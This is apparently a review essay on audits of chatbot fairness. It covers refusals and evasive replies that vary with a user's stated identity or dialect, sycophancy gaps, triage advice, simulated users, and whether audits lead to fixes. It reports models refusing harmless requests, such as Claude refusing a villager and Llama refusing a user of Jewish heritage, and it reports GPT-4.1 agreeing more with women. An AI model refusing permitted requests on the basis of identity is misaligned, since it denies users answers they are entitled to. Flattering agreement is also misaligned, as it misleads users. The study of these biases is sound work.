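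### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

Most users reveal who they are through how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect on more than 24,000 replies from two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B. The models had to respond in one sentence to an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics. In some versions the user stated that he was Black, white or Singaporean, while in others he didn't state his identity but the instruction contained features of African American English or Singlish.

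The researchers reported that stating a Black identity raised refusals, while dialect cues lowered them almost to zero and led to less-filtered content. Qwen never refused, so the finding about refusals comes from Gemma alone. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 "refusals" were outright, and stating a white identity produced more of those than any other condition. The other 1,705 were evasive replies, such as asking for the full prompt.

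| What the request contained | Evasive replies to about 2,200 prompts |
|---|---|
| A stated Black identity | 630 |
| A stated white or Singaporean identity | 424 on average |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

Much of the difference between stating an identity and writing in a dialect came from including a biography at all. White and Singaporean users who introduced themselves also got far more evasive replies than users who gave only the instruction in standard English. Singlish reduced evasion compared with standard English, but African American English did not.

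The extra penalty for stating a Black identity, which Haq and Saldías estimate at 7.5 percentage points compared with stating a white identity, is still a real difference in service. They attribute it to safety filters that react to words like "Black", but this is doubtful because so few of the replies were outright refusals. Gemma may sometimes have failed to interpret half a sentence, but that alone would not explain why it failed more often for a Black salesman than for a white one.

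There is less evidence of weaker filtering. Software scored how negatively each reply portrayed people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Compared with standard English, the result was 0.006 higher for African American English and 0.016 higher for Singlish. Less filtered replies were also sometimes more informative. When asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models referred vaguely to "legal trouble" if the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity, but said he had been convicted of corruption and had gone to prison if the user wrote in dialect.

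The dialect was also synthetic. The researchers drafted it with the help of language models and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but native speakers did not write it. They changed only the instruction and did not test long conversations. The results show how two models reacted to a few conspicuous features, and real speakers might get different replies.

Harvey (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in a minority dialect of English, and typing errors widened the gap. Shoppers can't easily notice this because the answers may look normal.

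### Differences in tone and support

Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, examined whether chatbots that answer users from different demographic groups answer them equally well. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and sent each to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B under eight identities, covering every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any of the requests.

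GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women. Llama's replies were less positive in tone towards older immigrant women than towards younger immigrant men. A hesitant answer could make someone less likely to ask for a promotion, but the gap in hedging was only about half a word in a 150-word reply.

These differences could easily be chance. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities in each of two models, which makes 112 comparisons for hedging and positivity alone. About six would be significant at the 5% level even if identity made no difference. The tables of the largest gaps contain three significant results, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. They also collected only one reply for each request and identity. They rightly call the findings exploratory. The evidence that the two models answered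 everyone's harmless career questions is stronger than the evidence that they spoke to people differently.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed real conversations, which contained about 47,000 messages after filtering. Some were transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and the rest came from another 110 people who talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. A model sorted the users' messages into five kinds, such as distress or asking for help, and the replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions or agreement with a belief. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply.

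| Chatbot | Users compared | Estimated difference in replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Women and men | Agreement with users' beliefs 19 points more likely for women |
| GPT-4.1 | Higher and lower psychological risk | Follow-up questions 27 points less likely for higher-risk users upset by outside events |
| Replika | Higher and lower psychological risk | Follow-up questions 26 points more likely for higher-risk users in inner distress |
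| Replika | Stronger and weaker attachment | Advice 28 points more likely for attached users upset by outside events |
| Character.AI | Stronger and weaker attachment | Emotional validation 22 points more likely for attached users upset by outside events |

If GPT-4.1 does agree with women's beliefs more often, women may be more exposed to sycophancy. But Chu and colleagues treat all comparisons between groups of users as exploratory. Only five differences passed their strictest statistical test, and all five concerned the topic of conversation. On both companion apps, the topic mattered more than the user's age or gender.

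The study also cannot show that a chatbot responded to a user's attachment or gender itself, because attached users may describe their problems differently and the five categories are too broad to capture that. Its great advantage is that it can detect changes over time. When people described inner distress, GPT-4.1's chance of asking a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week, which an audit of single messages would have missed.

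### Too much refusal and too little filtering

If a chatbot refuses to answer a science question because the user has little schooling, the user has to find the answer elsewhere and may have fewer places to look. Memory features could make this worse, because someone who mentions their background once may get poorer answers for months without knowing why.

A classifier trained mostly on standard English could fail to recognise a threat or a sign of despair in another dialect, and the chatbot might then answer as if nothing were wrong. Haq and Saldías did not test crisis situations, so this remains a risk to check.

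A model can both refuse harmless prompts and comply with harmful ones. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who had written only that Judaism was their heritage and identity. The same audit found weak protection against prompts targeting disabled people. Airavata, a regionally specialised model, had a harmful-compliance rate of 8.99% on prompts about mental disability. Refusing a harmless prompt directly affects the user, while complying with a harmful one can hurt people who never use the chatbot.

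An audit can also miss refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, point out that researchers often discard refusals before they score replies for bias. In one of their two datasets, a model refused prompts involving North Koreans 2.15 times as often as prompts involving Americans. None of the seven scoring methods they tried identified the gap. One method counted refusals as unbiased, so including refusals made the model look fairer.

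An operator should report refusals and the quality of answers separately for each group. It also needs to know which requests deserved a refusal. If one group asks for dangerous information more often, equal refusal rates could mean that the chatbot is refusing another group's harmless questions.

### Should a chatbot treat everyone identically?

Most of these audits assume that a reply should not change when only the user's identity changes. This is a good rule for a question about chemistry but a poor one for some questions about health.

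Suppose a 25-year-old and an 82-year-old each tell a chatbot that they have felt tired and confused since yesterday but have no fever. The 82-year-old may need more urgent advice, because sudden confusion can be the main sign of a serious infection in an older person. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that older adults, whose symptoms are often atypical, are underrepresented in the data behind medical AI. A chatbot that gave both people the advice suited to a typical young adult would pass a test for identical treatment, even though that advice could be inadequate for the older user.

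Those who prefer identical treatment can reasonably object that a chatbot allowed to adapt to a group can treat a stereotype as a need. Claude's refusal to the villager was also an adaptation, based on something in his biography. Medicine has had similar failures. The same article describes algorithms that used the cost of people's past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less had been spent on them, and the algorithms underestimated how urgently they needed help.

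Both positions can accept an equal standard of care, so they differ less than they seem to. The chatbot should be as likely to recognise an emergency in an older person as in a younger one, even if it has to ask them different questions. It should take age into account when age changes the medical risk. It may explain a term to someone because they have little schooling, but it should still give them the answer.

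A chatbot should urge people with the same symptoms to get help equally strongly whether or not they have insurance, because insurance does not change how dangerous the symptoms are. The advice on where to go should take insurance into account. *Solidarity or Segregation?* raises the concern that people with little access to care will treat a reassuring chatbot as a substitute for a doctor. Telling them to "ask your doctor" does not help if they don't have one.

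Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether race and barriers to care, such as lack of insurance, affected the advice given by OpenAI's health product. They gave it 60 medical cases in 16 versions each. Barriers to care did not significantly change how urgent its advice was. The advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, a difference that was also not significant.

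That is weak reassurance about race, because the data are compatible with anything from a rate 8 points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher. In one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the advice was not urgent enough in four of eight replies for a Black patient and one of eight for a white patient. With only eight replies for each patient, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to test that case again with many more replies.

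The product gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of its replies about emergencies, and an operator could equalize that rate across demographic groups without making the product any safer. The figure is uncertain because it comes from only two medical emergencies. A reply to the study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), reran the original cases on six leading models and found that much of the error rate depended on the format of the test.

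An audit has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable. For questions about emotions, *The Personalization Trap* (2025) asked people whether two users with different backgrounds, both trying to answer correctly, would give different answers, and dropped a question if at least 20% of the judgements were yes. Dropping these questions makes any remaining gap easier to call unfair, but it removes the cases where people most need an answer suited to them. For medical questions, an operator could keep those cases and ask clinicians and members of the group concerned what a good answer for each person would be.

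### Do simulated users show what real users experience?

Almost all the audits with invented users face the objection that no real person received the replies. A language model playing a person tends to produce a stereotype. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated survey answers with those of real people and found that the models exaggerated how much identity determines a person's answers. On questions about values in different countries, the language models predicted individuals' answers 11 to 22 percentage points less accurately than simple statistical models using the same demographic facts.

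In *The Personalization Trap*, 93% of annotators found the paper's invented user profiles more realistic than ones real people had written about themselves. An invented profile can match what people expect of a group better than the group's actual members do, so this problem is hard to spot by reading the profiles.

Simulated users also make fewer important mistakes than real people. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients named a relevant medical condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than human volunteers. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients' choices about where to seek care were either all correct or all incorrect across ten attempts. Real people's choices varied much more. If people with less education or weaker English leave out symptoms or overlook good suggestions more often than others, an audit using simulated users could miss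 a large gap between groups.

A counterfactual test can show that a model reacts to a demographic detail, even if the test's user is a caricature. For example, if a model answers a question but refuses it when the user mentions a village, and the difference holds up over repeated attempts, the model is reacting to the village. The test cannot show how many users meet the problem or how badly it affects them, but it can find a fault before users encounter it.

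This is a good defence of the method as a search for faults, but it does not justify quoting Claude's 11% refusal rate as the rate for real people with little schooling. Measuring that rate would require real users, and large studies with them are possible. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 paid participants in the UK and the US, from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country, to evaluate 28 models. Their preferences don't measure harm, however, since people can prefer a wrong reply. A better audit would give people from each group a task with a known answer, as Bean and colleagues did, and compare the groups' success rates.

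### Has monitoring led to repairs?

Monitoring helps users only if somebody acts on what it finds. Evidence that it helps should include a measured gap between demographic groups, a fix, and a second measurement showing a smaller gap. Nothing published appears to document all three for a public chatbot, let alone show that its users were better off afterwards.

The nearest example is face-analysis software. Earlier audits had publicly reported that Microsoft's and Amazon's products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men. After both companies released updates, *Saving Face* (2020) tested the products on a new set of photographs and found gaps between the best- and worst-served groups of 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. The gap for another company, Clarifai, was 19.10 points.

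This is fairly good evidence that public audits can lead to repairs, although large companies might have improved their products anyway. But the study also found large gaps on other tasks, and the researchers suggest that companies may fix only what auditors have publicly tested. Chatbots perform far more tasks than face software, so an operator could easily repair its results on one test and leave most of the problem in place.

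Chatbot companies have published parts of the process of finding a gap between groups, repairing it and testing again. OpenAI repeats its first-person fairness test for new models, but the scores it has published since GPT-5.1 show no clear improvement. OpenAI found earlier that reinforcement learning reduced bias, but this was ordinary training rather than a repair made in response to a gap.

Newer models look better on some tests. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found very small differences by race and sex when GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini assessed dental X-rays. But the study varied the patient's race and sex, not the user's, and nobody had given the older models the same test, so it can't show that a gap has closed.

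A second measurement should report each group's results as well as the gap between them, because the gap can close without improving service for anyone. For example, Claude's refusal rates of 11% and 3.6% would become equal if it refused everyone 11% of the time. The operator should repeat the original test and add new wordings, because a developer can train a model to pass questions it has already seen. The operator should also check other groups, because a fix for one group can make the chatbot worse for another.

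Companies may already be making repairs without announcing them, because an announcement would mean admitting the fault. Outsiders can check for themselves. The questions Poole-Dayan and colleagues used have fixed answers, so software could score the latest Claude on the same questions and biographies, and show whether it still refuses to answer the user described as a villager.
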